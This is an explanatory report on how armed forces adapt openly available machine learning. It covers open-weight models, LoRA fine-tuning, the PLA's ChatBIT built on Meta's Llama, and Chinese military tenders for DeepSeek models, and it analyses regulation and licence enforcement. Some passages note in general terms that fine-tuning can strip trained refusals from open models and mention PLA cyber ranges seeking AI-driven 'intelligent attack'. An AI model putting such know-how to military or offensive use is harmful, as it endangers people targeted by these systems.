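# Military use of openly available machine learning, and the idea of an AI arms race

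## Military machine learning and the rules that apply to it

Machine learning programs learn tasks from examples, whereas older software follows rules written by a programmer. Armed forces use machine learning to sort images and signals, plan operations, steer vehicles and, since the arrival of large language models (systems that read and produce text), do office work. Companies and universities built much of the underlying technology for civilians, but it is dual-use, meaning that it also has military uses. Some of these developers publish their models for anyone to download, and an armed force can often adapt a published model and run it on its own computers without asking anyone.

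Openly available machine learning is hard to control in practice, because most rules on technology assume a seller, a border crossing or a regulator. It also feeds an argument about competition between states. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war, states flatly in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI that an arms race is underway. In September 2026, the Pentagon's top AI officer borrowed a term from arms control when he answered calls for a slowdown in AI by rejecting "unilateral disarmament" (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

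### What armed forces do with it

Intelligence analysis is the clearest example. Drones, satellites and radio receivers collect more data than analysts can review, so a model first marks the frames that show vehicles or the conversations that mention a place. The US military does much of this work on Maven, a platform for combining and analysing data. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to an official count reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

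Planning software forecasts an enemy's movements or predicts when an engine will need a spare part. Target recognition software compares sensor data with known classes of object, such as tanks or radars. Navigation models steer aircraft, trucks or ships using data from their sensors. Cyber operations use models to find flaws in software, either to repair them or to use them to break in.

Paperwork may well be the largest category by number of users. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the expansion of the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform from Google's Gemini to versions of ChatGPT and Grok. Graham put the platform's use at more than 2 million people in a single week. The uses officials have boasted of include writing reports to Congress, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale,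 2026). Usage figures like Graham's show how far AI has spread through a military bureaucracy, but they are poor evidence about weapons.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that analyses information or proposes actions, including targets, for a human to decide on. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a stored profile, such as the heat signature of a type of vehicle, so the person who activates it does not choose the particular target.

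Neither definition depends on how advanced the software is. Some landmines count as autonomous weapons under the definition in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), although they contain no AI. The definition excludes drones that fly themselves to a point on the map or lock on to a target that a person has already picked.

Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, distinguish the two kinds of system by where they operate in the targeting cycle. They divide the cycle into four phases: setting objectives, identifying targets and choosing the means of attack, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only in the third phase, but decision-support systems can operate in any phase, so they may shape a decision to use force long before an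 attack.

An autonomous weapon that mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle may fire at the bus, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person acts on it. Human review is a safeguard, but it can weaken because people tend to trust a machine's output more than they should, which psychologists call automation bias. Blanchard and Bruun warn that the human can become a passive approver of whatever the software recommends. For example, an officer who approves a long list of targets at a few seconds each is formally in charge, but the software has largely made the decisions.

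Most current activity is also in decision support. The ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) describes such systems as fully integrated into today's armed conflicts. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker write that three Israeli systems, Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, facilitated a significant civilian death toll in Gaza. None of the three is a foundation model, the large general-purpose kind that underlies ChatGPT, so a rule aimed only at the most powerful models would miss systems like these.

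### Open-weight and closed models

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs its task well. The weights hold what the model has learned. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the resulting weights are stored in files that anyone can copy for almost nothing.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, such as Meta's Llama or R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. People often loosely call these models "open source", but most developers don't release the training data and code that full open source would include. The weights of a closed model stay on servers run by its developer or a host, and users can only send it requests over a network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones. A year-old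 model is often good enough for translating or summarising documents.

Fine-tuning, one of two techniques for building on someone else's model, is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised set of data. A general language model trained on little text about artillery can learn an army's abbreviations and report formats from thousands of examples, at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training. Some developers also let customers fine-tune closed models, but the training runs on the developers' servers, where they can inspect the data.

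Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. The user sends the stronger model many questions, saves the answers, and trains the smaller model to produce similar ones. As Khlaaf and colleagues stress, ordinary access to a model's outputs can be enough to reproduce much of its behaviour without its weights, which weakens any policy that relies on keeping the weights secret.

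*Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives several reasons for armed forces to prefer open weights. A military can run an open model on its own classified network and retrain it as conditions in the field change. It can also hand maintenance to a different contractor, because no single company controls the weights. The brief compares this with the US Army's insistence on getting the technical data for its helicopters, without which only the manufacturer can service them.

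### Why nobody can take published weights back

If a developer learns that a foreign army is using a model it has published, it can delete the files from its own page, and the site that hosts them can remove other public copies. Neither step affects copies already downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025, the company found that an update had made its closed model GPT-4o excessively flattering, and it restored the previous version for everyone. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

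The developer also cannot see what the army does with the model. The army loads the weights onto its own computer, which need not be connected to the internet, and runs the model there. No requests go to the developer, so the developer has no log to read and no account to suspend.

Safeguards on open-weight models give little protection. A filter that blocks forbidden questions is a separate program, and whoever runs the model can leave it out. Developers also train refusals into the weights themselves, but a small amount of fine-tuning can undo this. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, with some authority, because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese developer Z.AI, publishes open-weight models. They regard filtering dangerous material out of the training data as among the most durable defences,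 since a user cannot reactivate a skill that the model never acquired. That may work for the chemistry of nerve agents, but it is hard to see how it could work for translation or for recognising trucks in photographs, where military and civilian uses require the same skill.

Even when published, the largest models need expensive hardware and skilled engineers. Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors, and national armed forces are well resourced.

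### Four routes from civilian work to military use

The first route is to adapt open weights that someone else published, usually by fine-tuning them on military documents. The publisher may be a company in a rival country whose licence forbids military use, but it has no technical means of preventing that use once the weights have been downloaded.

A military can also adopt an open model from its own country, as China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), can with DeepSeek's models. Foreign companies and governments then have no licence to invoke or shipment to stop. The developer's own government might otherwise have objected, but in this case it is the customer.

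A third way to obtain a model is to distill a closed one. Unlike the other two, this gives the closed model's developer a chance to intervene, because the developer handles every question during the copying and may detect the pattern and close the accounts. Once the user has collected enough answers, the developer can no longer prevent the copying, and the distilled model runs as privately as any downloaded one.

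The last route is the reuse of small open software, such as a program that finds people and vehicles in video images and fits on a cheap computer aboard a drone. Such programs are the hardest to trace because they are small and common. This route is the least remarkable of the four, because militaries have long built on open software. CSIS notes that US Navy warships and missile-warning satellites run on systems derived from Linux, the free operating system.

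### The rules and the moments at which they act

Five kinds of formal control could bear on these uses, each at a different moment.

- Civilian AI laws act mostly at release, when a developer puts a model on the market, and the European Union's AI Act excludes systems that serve solely military purposes.
- Usage policies, the licences or terms in which a developer says what its model may be used for, bind a user from the moment of download or sign-up, and the developer can enforce them during use only if it can observe that use.
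- Export controls act at transfer, by requiring a government licence before anyone sends listed goods, software or knowledge to foreigners, generally with an exemption for technology that is already public.
- A military's own directives and weapons reviews act at development or purchase and again before a system enters service, when the military's own officials and lawyers decide whether it meets their rules and whether international law would forbid it.
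- The law of war acts at use, by limiting whom and what a force may attack and by making people answerable for the attacks they order.

Some civilian rules are also limited by a compute threshold, meaning they apply only to models trained with more than a stated number of arithmetic operations. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations. Khlaaf and colleagues observed in 2024 that almost no existing model reached this threshold, so the order's reporting requirements did not cover the models that militaries were then using.

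### One model, followed through the rules

In a hypothetical case, a company publishes an open-weight model for hospitals and travellers that turns speech in forty languages into written English. The licence forbids military use. A signals unit in a foreign army downloads the model, and its engineers fine-tune it on two hundred hours of intercepted radio traffic that the unit's linguists have already transcribed and translated. Once the model can handle static, slang and call signs, the engineers copy it to laptops that are never connected to the internet. Analysts read the translations and pass anything interesting to the officers who plan artillery fire.

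The civilian AI law applied, if at all, on the day of release, when the company had to document a translation tool for hospitals. Export controls could have applied when the army downloaded the model, but the files were public. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that even the January 2025 US rule that controlled some model weights left out those that developers release publicly. Khawam (2026) therefore argues, in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, that such controls work only at the right chokepoints. The army has broken the licence, but the company will probably never know unless someone publishes a paper or leaks a document. Even then, it has few good options. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite the reported Chinese military use of Meta's models, against Meta's explicit terms, as evidence of how hard such licences are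 to enforce.

The army's own rules are more likely to apply to a translation program that a unit downloads for free. The procurement office would have no purchase to approve, but a careful army would still require the unit to register and test the software. A weapons review would probably not take place, because a translation program applies no force.

If the army had paid the company to do the fine-tuning, the company would have known who its customer was, and its government might have required an export licence. If the unit had sent its recordings to a closed model on the company's servers, the company could have detected the traffic and cut it off.

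The claim that military AI has "little regulatory oversight" means that few bodies outside the armed forces can inspect or refuse a use of it. A drug regulator can keep a medicine off the market until it has seen the trials, but no comparable authority exists for machine learning on a signals unit's laptops. The law still applies to such uses. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, the ICRC stressed that the duty to comply with the law always falls on the humans who use a system, not on the system itself.

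Suppose a translation model renders "we are moving the wounded" as "we are moving the weapons", and an officer orders fire on a farmhouse. The law of war required the officer to do everything feasible to verify the target, and the mistranslation does not remove that duty. The duty may not be enforced, however, because an outside investigator would need the recording, the faulty translation and the version of the model that produced it, and the army holds all three.

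## ChatBIT: a Chinese military chatbot built on Meta's Llama

ChatBIT, a chatbot that answers questions on military subjects, is the best-known case of an army's researchers adapting a foreign company's open weights. It is built on Llama, the family of language models from the American company Meta. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) presented it in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, a seven-page article in a journal of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. It became news abroad on 1 November 2024, when Reuters published Pomfret and Pang's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (2024). On the same day, the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, published Cheung's *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (2024), a wider survey of Llama in Chinese military and police research.

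### What the researchers built

Two of the military article's six authors worked at the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body, three at the Beijing Institute of Technology and one at Minzu University. The name had already appeared, as "our ChatBIT", in *Evaluation on ChatGPT for Chinese Language Understanding* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a civilian study of how well ChatGPT handled Chinese idioms, summaries and slang. The two articles share authors, and BIT is the usual abbreviation of the Beijing Institute of Technology, so the military version probably grew out of a university chatbot.

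Zhang and colleagues wanted a language model to help with open-source intelligence, which is intelligence drawn from public material such as news reports, journals and social media. (The term is unrelated to open-source software.) They judged existing models too prone to hallucination, or making false statements in fluent prose, so they collected about 100,000 dialogue records on military topics from the internet and fine-tuned Llama on them.

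A record in this kind of fine-tuning typically pairs a question with a good answer. The model predicts the answer one word fragment at a time, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct fragment more likely next time.

ChatBIT's training records were public. Cheung writes that Chinese researchers have also built training sets from classified documents and live operational data, though the article he cites for this is about policing.

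Zhang and colleagues hoped to move beyond intelligence analysis and, once they had refined the model, to explore "strategic planning, simulation training and command decision-making" (quoted in Pomfret and Pang). Others at the Academy were more cautious that year. In *类ChatGPT赋能指挥控制的情报提升和情报局限*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), from the same Academy information centre as one of ChatBIT's authors, expected ChatGPT-like tools to bring commanders either large gains in intelligence or, because of the tools' limitations, "catastrophic consequences". Wu, Guo and Hou (2024) concluded in *The impact of multi-modal large language models*, published in the same journal issue as the ChatBIT article, that models that handle images and sound were not yet ready for direct use.

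### Which Llama it was

News reports differ on the base model. One version of the Reuters story gives it as "Llama 2 13B", with a release date of February 2023. The Japan Times has "an earlier Llama 2 13B", and Pakistan Today has "an earlier Llama 13B". Cheung describes the model as based on Llama 2 but cites the paper that introduced the first Llama. In July 2025, *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI*, a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, still gave the base model as Llama 2.

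ChatBIT was almost certainly built on the first Llama. Zhang and colleagues name LLaMA-13B in both the Chinese and English abstracts of their article. The release date in the Reuters story also fits only the first version, since Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) did not publish *Llama 2* until July of that year. Cheung's other details, a paper dated 27 February 2023 and a training text of one trillion tokens (word fragments), also fit the first version. The "13B" in both names stands for 13 billion weights.

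The licence terms depend on the version of Llama. Meta offered the first Llama to people who applied to use it for non-commercial research, but copies soon circulated outside that process. It released Llama 2 to almost anyone, including businesses.

### Low-rank adaptation

Retraining all 13 billion weights takes several expensive processors. Cheung describes a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), and cites the ChatBIT article in support, so the team probably used LoRA.

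A language model consists largely of matrices, which are rectangular grids of weights. As text passes through the model, each matrix W multiplies a list of numbers that represents a piece of the text and produces a new list. Full fine-tuning can change every entry in W. LoRA leaves W alone and adds a correction to it:

W' = W + BA

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. Their product has the same shape as W, but far fewer numbers determine it. If W has four rows and four columns, B can be a single column of four numbers and A a single row of four. Their product has sixteen entries, but the training software adjusts only eight numbers. The sixteen entries therefore cannot vary freely, because every row of the correction is a multiple of A. The number of columns in B, here one, is called the rank. A higher rank allows more varied corrections but takes more computing resources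 to train. Engineers usually start B at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as it did before.

The saving is much greater at full size. These figures illustrate a model the size of Llama 13B and are not ChatBIT's actual settings. Such a model has 40 layers, and the matrices that engineers most often adapt measure 5,120 by 5,120, or about 26.2 million weights each. At rank 8, A and B each hold 5,120 × 8 = 40,960 numbers, for a total of 81,920 per matrix. An engineer who adapts two matrices per layer therefore trains 81,920 × 2 × 40 = 6,553,600 numbers, or about 0.05% of the model's 13 billion weights.

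At two bytes per number, the finished correction takes up 13 megabytes, while the model itself takes up 26 gigabytes. LoRA's saving in memory during training matters more. Full fine-tuning of a model this size commonly needs around 200 gigabytes, because the software also has to store how each weight it trains has been changing. With LoRA, the frozen model accounts for most of the memory, and one good processor is enough.

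A university laboratory can afford that, and no regulator would notice the purchase. A compute threshold would not have helped either. Meta needed about 8 × 10^22 operations to train the first Llama 13B, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. That is less than a thousandth of the 10^26 threshold in the rescinded US executive order, and the fine-tuning added very little. The approach is not unique to China. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (2024) describes similar work for the US Army.

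### What the test scores measured

Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot that university researchers had fine-tuned from the same Llama model in early 2023. They scored both models' answers to military questions with BLEU and ROUGE, which measure overlap with a reference answer. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, is based on the share of short word sequences in the model's answer that also occur in the reference. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between.

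ChatBIT led by 2.39 points on BLEU, 3.21 on ROUGE-1, 2.26 on ROUGE-2 and 1.59 on ROUGE-L. These scores normally run from 0 to 100. The abstract gives only the margins, not the scores themselves, and a two-point lead means more when scores are near 10 than near 60.

Word overlap is a poor measure of accuracy. If the reference answer is "The radar has a range of 400 kilometres", the answer "The radar has a range of 40 kilometres" matches seven of the eight words despite being wrong by a factor of ten. "It can detect aircraft 400 kilometres away" is correct but matches only two. Zhang and colleagues set out to reduce hallucination, which these measures barely detect, so their conclusion that ChatBIT provides "more accurate and reliable information" needs better evidence than the scores.

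ChatBIT probably also benefited from the choice of comparison. A model fine-tuned on military dialogues picks up their phrasing, which raises its overlap score if the reference answers have the same style. Cheung notes that Llama's original training text contained little Chinese. If the test questions were in Chinese, as seems likely, some of ChatBIT's lead may reflect better Chinese rather than a better grasp of military matters. A comparison with a good Chinese model would have been more informative.

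Cheung also reports two sample answers. When asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT correctly described the lab's work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna answered incorrectly. ChatBIT also gave the fuller explanation of "combat power contribution rate", a measure for evaluating weapons. According to Cheung, the Academy's researchers took this performance as a sign that the model was ready for military question answering and operational support.

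Two answers are weak evidence for that conclusion, and an analyst could find one of them with a web search. A test of military value would give working analysts real tasks with and without ChatBIT, and record how long they took, how many errors they made and how often they caught the model's mistakes.

Pomfret and Pang wrote that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Some reports instead credited ChatBIT itself with 90% of GPT-4's ability, and the figure appeared in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta's open-source Llama model*. The figure came from a test of Vicuna, whose developers had GPT-4 grade a set of answers. The grades put Vicuna at about 90% of the quality of ChatGPT, which at the time normally ran on a weaker model than GPT-4. ChatBIT's lead of two or three points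 over Vicuna in word overlap does not show that its ability is anywhere near GPT-4's.

### Radar jamming and simulated forces

Some other projects in Cheung's survey are closer to combat. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state defence conglomerate, used Llama 2 in a simulation of self-defence jamming, in which an aircraft sends out signals to confuse an enemy's radar. Llama 2 chose the overall jamming settings, and a reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, made quick adjustments as the simulated enemy manoeuvred. Cheung reports that the combination raised reward scores by roughly 25 to 31%.

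Researchers write the reward formula, which might add points for each second that the radar loses the aircraft and subtract points for wasted power. A reward 25 to 31% higher does not mean that 25 to 31% more aircraft would survive, and a real radar crew can react in ways that the simulation leaves out. Still, unlike ChatBIT's BLEU and ROUGE scores, the AVIC researchers' reward measured performance on the task itself, though only in simulation.

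Researchers at an institute of NORINCO, a state arms maker under US sanctions, explored using Llama 2 for computer-generated forces, the software-controlled units that fill out a simulated battle. These units can become predictable if they follow a fixed script. A language model could make their behaviour more varied by choosing a plan based on a description of the terrain and the enemy's movements. Cheung reproduces a diagram of a training loop for the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 but reports no performance figures.

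His survey also covers policing, where researchers have studied Llama-based models for summarising incident reports and deciding which calls officers should answer first, including in Yueqing, a city in eastern China.

All of these projects are known from published articles, which are an uneven guide to what the PLA does. Researchers have reasons to publish successes and may not be allowed to publish the most important work.

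### Meta's licence and its response

Pomfret and Pang quote Meta's 2024 terms, which prohibited use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Neither they nor Cheung quote the licence for the first Llama, which Meta released in February 2023, so it is not certain which clause the ChatBIT team broke.

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any PLA use of its models was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". In a report carried by Pakistan Today, a Meta spokesperson called the alleged role of one "outdated" American model "irrelevant" when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. The company also told Mobile World Live that Chinese firms were releasing open models at least as fast as American ones. That same month, Meta changed its policy to let US government agencies and defence contractors use Llama.

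Meta seems to have had no effective remedy against the researchers. It might have sued in an American court, but it would have struggled to collect damages from a Chinese military academy, and no judgment would have retrieved the weights. It could have stopped publishing new models, but that would have denied them to every legitimate user. Cheung calls such licence restrictions "paper tigers", and he is right about enforcement. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), similarly told Reuters that he saw no way to keep China out of the "cookie jar", because Chinese and American scientists collaborate so closely.

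RSIS suggests using Llama Guard, Meta's program for detecting harmful outputs, but the PLA could leave it out. It also points to BLOOM, an open model that its developers released with usage restrictions, but those are licence terms like Meta's. Its third proposal is an early-warning system for suspicious military uses. This is more promising, since ChatBIT came to light through a published article, but it would fail once PLA researchers stopped publishing.

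### How much Llama helped the PLA

Cheung also writes that the PLA's adaptations of Llama are "improving the country's national defense capabilities", but the evidence for this is much weaker than for his point about enforcement. Kyle Miller, also of CSET, saw in the article only "a simple Q and A bot" that could answer basic questions about the military. Mobile World Live quoted him as adding that newer Chinese models were better than Llama 13B anyway.

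Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president for AI research at Meta, also doubted that the team had achieved much, calling 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens used to train most models. Meta had an interest in playing the matter down, and the comparison is not quite fair, because fine-tuning always uses far less data than the original training. Vicuna's developers, for example, used about 70,000 conversations. The base model is a better reason for doubt, because it was small and, by late 2024, old. Fine-tuning such a model on questions and answers can change the style and focus of its responses, but is unlikely to make it good at strategy.

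None of the 2024 reporting showed that the PLA had fielded ChatBIT. Zhang and colleagues did not specify whether it had entered service, Reuters could not confirm its capabilities, and China's defence ministry did not reply to questions.

Llama may have mattered more at the start. The university project was under way by September 2023, when there were fewer good open models. Without Llama, the team might have had to wait some months for a Chinese model of similar quality. According to Miller, better Chinese models were available by the time the story broke.

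The researchers did gain practice, much of which carries over to other models. A LoRA correction fits only the model it was trained on, but a team can reuse its dialogue records and training software with whatever open model is best at the time. In *Artificial Eyes*, a report from the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) judged that the PLA had likely procured generative AI for intelligence work, and that the PLA and China's defence industry had very likely used foreign models to develop intelligence tools. These judgments concern the PLA as a whole and are not evidence that it fielded ChatBIT.

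Li, Liu and Zheng (2026), two of whom work for a body under China's Central Military Commission, later used the same technique, LoRA, on a Chinese model from DeepSeek instead of Llama. *一种面向特定信息领域的大模型命名实体识别方法* covers how to extract the names of people, places and organisations from open-source text.

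## DeepSeek models in Chinese military procurement

By early 2025, Chinese military researchers had little need for Llama. DeepSeek, founded in 2023, published the weights of its V3 model in December 2024 and, a month later, those of R1, which reasons through a problem in writing before it answers. By February, PLA units were asking suppliers for DeepSeek's models. Outsiders know about this mostly from tenders, the notices in which a unit describes what it wants to buy and invites companies to bid.

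### What a tender proves

A PLA purchase may begin with a notice of intent, followed by a request for quotations or an open tender, and then the announcement of a winner. The winner must then deliver a working product, and the unit must accept it and use it. Most of the notices that researchers quote come from the start of this process, so they are good evidence of demand but poor evidence of delivery or use in battle.

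CSET has the largest collection. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used keywords and GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to select these requests from a larger set. The model also translated them. The researchers then read a large subset themselves and consulted the original Chinese. Their definition of "AI-related" includes drones, chips and data collection, so not all of the requests are for AI models.

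None of the requests was for a major weapons system. Most of those Probasco and colleagues reviewed had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. They infer that the PLA is trying out prototypes and expects some to fail. The collection does not include classified purchases. The notices are no longer online, and CSET does not cite them individually, so outsiders cannot easily check the quotations.

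CSET separately collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from the same two years, with 1,560 different winners. An award is stronger evidence than a request, because a company has taken on the work. Dividing the awards by the requests would not give a success rate, though, because the two collections may not cover the same purchases.

Other researchers have searched for DeepSeek by name, including Haver at Recorded Future and Cheung and Lau, who wrote *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* for the Jamestown Foundation. That paper and Reuters' own review of tenders, patents and papers were both published in October 2025. In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick updated CSET's work in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, extending the search to more recent notices.

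| Study | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Haver | February to late May 2025 | Over 150 references to DeepSeek, some of them to the same document |
| Cheung and Lau | Six months of 2025 | Dozens of separate documents calling for DeepSeek-based tools |
| Reuters | 2025, up to October | A dozen tenders for DeepSeek, one for Alibaba's Qwen |
| McFaul and Bresnick | Three years, up to April 2026 | Thousands of AI-related documents, with hundreds of requests for American-designed AI hardware |

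These counts probably overlap, so they cannot be added together. Jamestown gave Reuters its study before publication, and Reuters could not verify all the tenders in it. The counts are also small compared with the PLA's total number of procurement notices. Its procurement platform posts about 25,000 a day, according to Cheung and Lau, or several million in six months.

McFaul and Bresnick promised a further study of the PLA's purchases of language models, and that study might include a proper count. In early October 2026, it was not among the latest publications on CSET's *Reports* page.

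### Four requests in detail

According to McFaul and Bresnick, a PLA unit asked in August 2025 for a system that would use a DeepSeek model to translate, extract key information, answer questions, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Language models routinely do the first four tasks. V3 and R1 read only text, however, so other programs would have to process the flight paths and images and pass the results to DeepSeek as text. The system would then support decisions, several steps away from any use of force. For example, a tracking program might find that an aircraft had turned back at the same point three days in a row, and DeepSeek could put that in a report beside a translated news item about a naval exercise.

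Another unit wanted DeepSeek in a command system for a "cluster" of unmanned vehicles, which McFaul and Bresnick think could coordinate drone swarms. A language model is too slow to steer a drone: if it takes three seconds to write a reply, a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 60 metres in that time. More plausibly, the model would turn a commander's order, say to search a ridge and hold two drones in reserve, into tasks for each vehicle, and conventional software would fly the drones. Whether such a system counts as an autonomous weapon depends on who approves the targets, which is unclear from the published extract. Reuters found a related patent filing from Beihang University, which is using DeepSeek to help drone swarms make better decisions when targeting small drones and light aircraft.

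The clearest request for an offensive skill came in March 2025 from a military unit in Anhui Province. It wanted a cyber range, a closed network on which people practise attacking and defending computers, that would work with "DeepSeek and other large models". The required functions included "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes several newer records from a congressional investigation, including a July 2026 cyber range notice that uses the same two phrases. The repeated phrases may be stock wording, or the PLA may still have been looking for a product it had failed to get the year before. The investigators identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

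A model that can break into a practice network can probably break into a real one with the same flaws, and open models have become much better at this since the Anhui notice. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, cites an American developer's finding from September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, another Chinese company, could build complete cyber exploits on its own. The developer found its ability comparable to that of Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A range designed for "other large models" could switch to Zhipu's.

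In May 2025, a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States had barred from export to China since 2022. It wanted the chips for research on electromagnetic and infrared "characterization" using two language models, DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B. "Characterization" here probably means modelling how objects appear to radar and heat sensors, which helps designers hide an aircraft or build a missile that can find one. The laboratory may have wanted the models to write simulation code or interpret the results, since language models are not normally used to calculate radar reflections.

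The number of chips suggests that the laboratory may have planned to retrain the models on its own data. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per weight, the larger model takes up 140 gigabytes and the smaller one 64, so three or four chips could run both. Full fine-tuning needs roughly 16 bytes per weight, or 1,120 gigabytes for the larger model, which would fit in the 1,280 gigabytes of sixteen H100s. However, the laboratory could also have wanted the spare capacity for simulations.

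The only 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had published by then was a version of Meta's Llama 3.3, which DeepSeek had trained further on answers from R1. If the laboratory meant that model by "DeepSeek-70B", it was asking for an adapted American model, and Meta's ban on military use still formally applied.

### Evidence of delivery

Private companies have won most of the PLA's contracts for DeepSeek tools, according to Cheung and Lau. One of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, an IT firm. In February 2026 the PLA barred the firm from military procurement for a year because it had submitted falsified bidding materials, which is a reason to be careful with contract awards too.

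Haver cites a claim by TRS, a Chinese contractor, that it has supplied the PLA with a DeepSeek-based model for open-source intelligence. The claim is more direct evidence than a tender, but Haver warns that companies selling such tools have an incentive to exaggerate. In February 2025, the state arms maker Norinco unveiled a military vehicle that can drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour on combat-support tasks. Officials promoted it as an early showcase for DeepSeek. Reuters could not establish whether all the products in its records had been built.

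Some performance claims are implausible. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University described a DeepSeek-powered system that assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which they said would take human planners 48 hours. That is about 208 scenarios a second, far too many for a language model to reason through in writing without an enormous number of chips, so an ordinary simulation program probably did most of the computation. The human figure is also implausible, since it allows planners about 17 seconds per scenario.

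### Why the PLA wants open models

In May 2026, the PLA requested comments on a project that required four Chinese model families (DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and MiniMax's models) to run entirely on an internal military network with no internet access. The PLA wanted the models for developing software and AI agents, according to IANS. An open model can easily be run on such a network, whereas the developer of a closed model would have to hand over the model's weights.

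The PLA can also adapt the models itself. In a notice from October 2024, before R1 existed, it requested Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network where staff could modify them for local use. In another from January 2026, it requested command-system servers that would support development with both Qwen and DeepSeek, so that it would not depend on one company's model.

A military unit can name DeepSeek in a tender and have any qualified contractor install it without the developer's agreement, so the name alone is not evidence that DeepSeek took part. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that the company "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. DeepSeek did not respond to questions about military use. The congressional investigators also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit visited Zhipu's headquarters several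 times. They had only "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between Zhipu and the unit, and did not say what the visitors discussed.

DeepSeek's models can also run on Chinese chips, since any processor with enough memory can run them once engineers have written the software for it. Shanxi 100 Trust builds its systems mainly on Huawei's Kunpeng and Ascend processors. Running a model is also much easier than training one, which takes thousands of chips working together for weeks, so a chip that is poorly suited to training may still be good enough to run a model in a military office.

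### What PLA authors doubt

Chinese military researchers have published both praise and criticism of DeepSeek, much of which Cheung and Lau summarise. Some of the praise is hard to believe. Li Wei and three colleagues at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology claim in a conference paper that DeepSeek needs about 40% less energy for training than systems in GPT-4's class. Another paper describes DeepSeek as one-eighth the size of GPT-4 and therefore suitable for drones. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size or energy use. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models each have 671 billion weights, which take up hundreds of gigabytes, so a drone could carry only the much smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1.

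The criticism is more useful. Experts at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy consider R1 too large for small autonomous platforms. They prefer V3 there, but find that it reasons less deeply and sometimes produces unstable or risky tactical outputs, including over-aggressive target assignments. (Their point about size is mistaken, or has become garbled in the retelling, because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3's base model and the two are equally large.)

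An unstable model may give two different plans for the same situation, because language models normally generate text with some randomness and small changes in phrasing can change their output. An over-aggressive model might assign a missile to a vehicle that nobody has identified yet. A staff officer could catch that mistake by reading the plan, but there may not be time, because the main attraction of such systems is speed.

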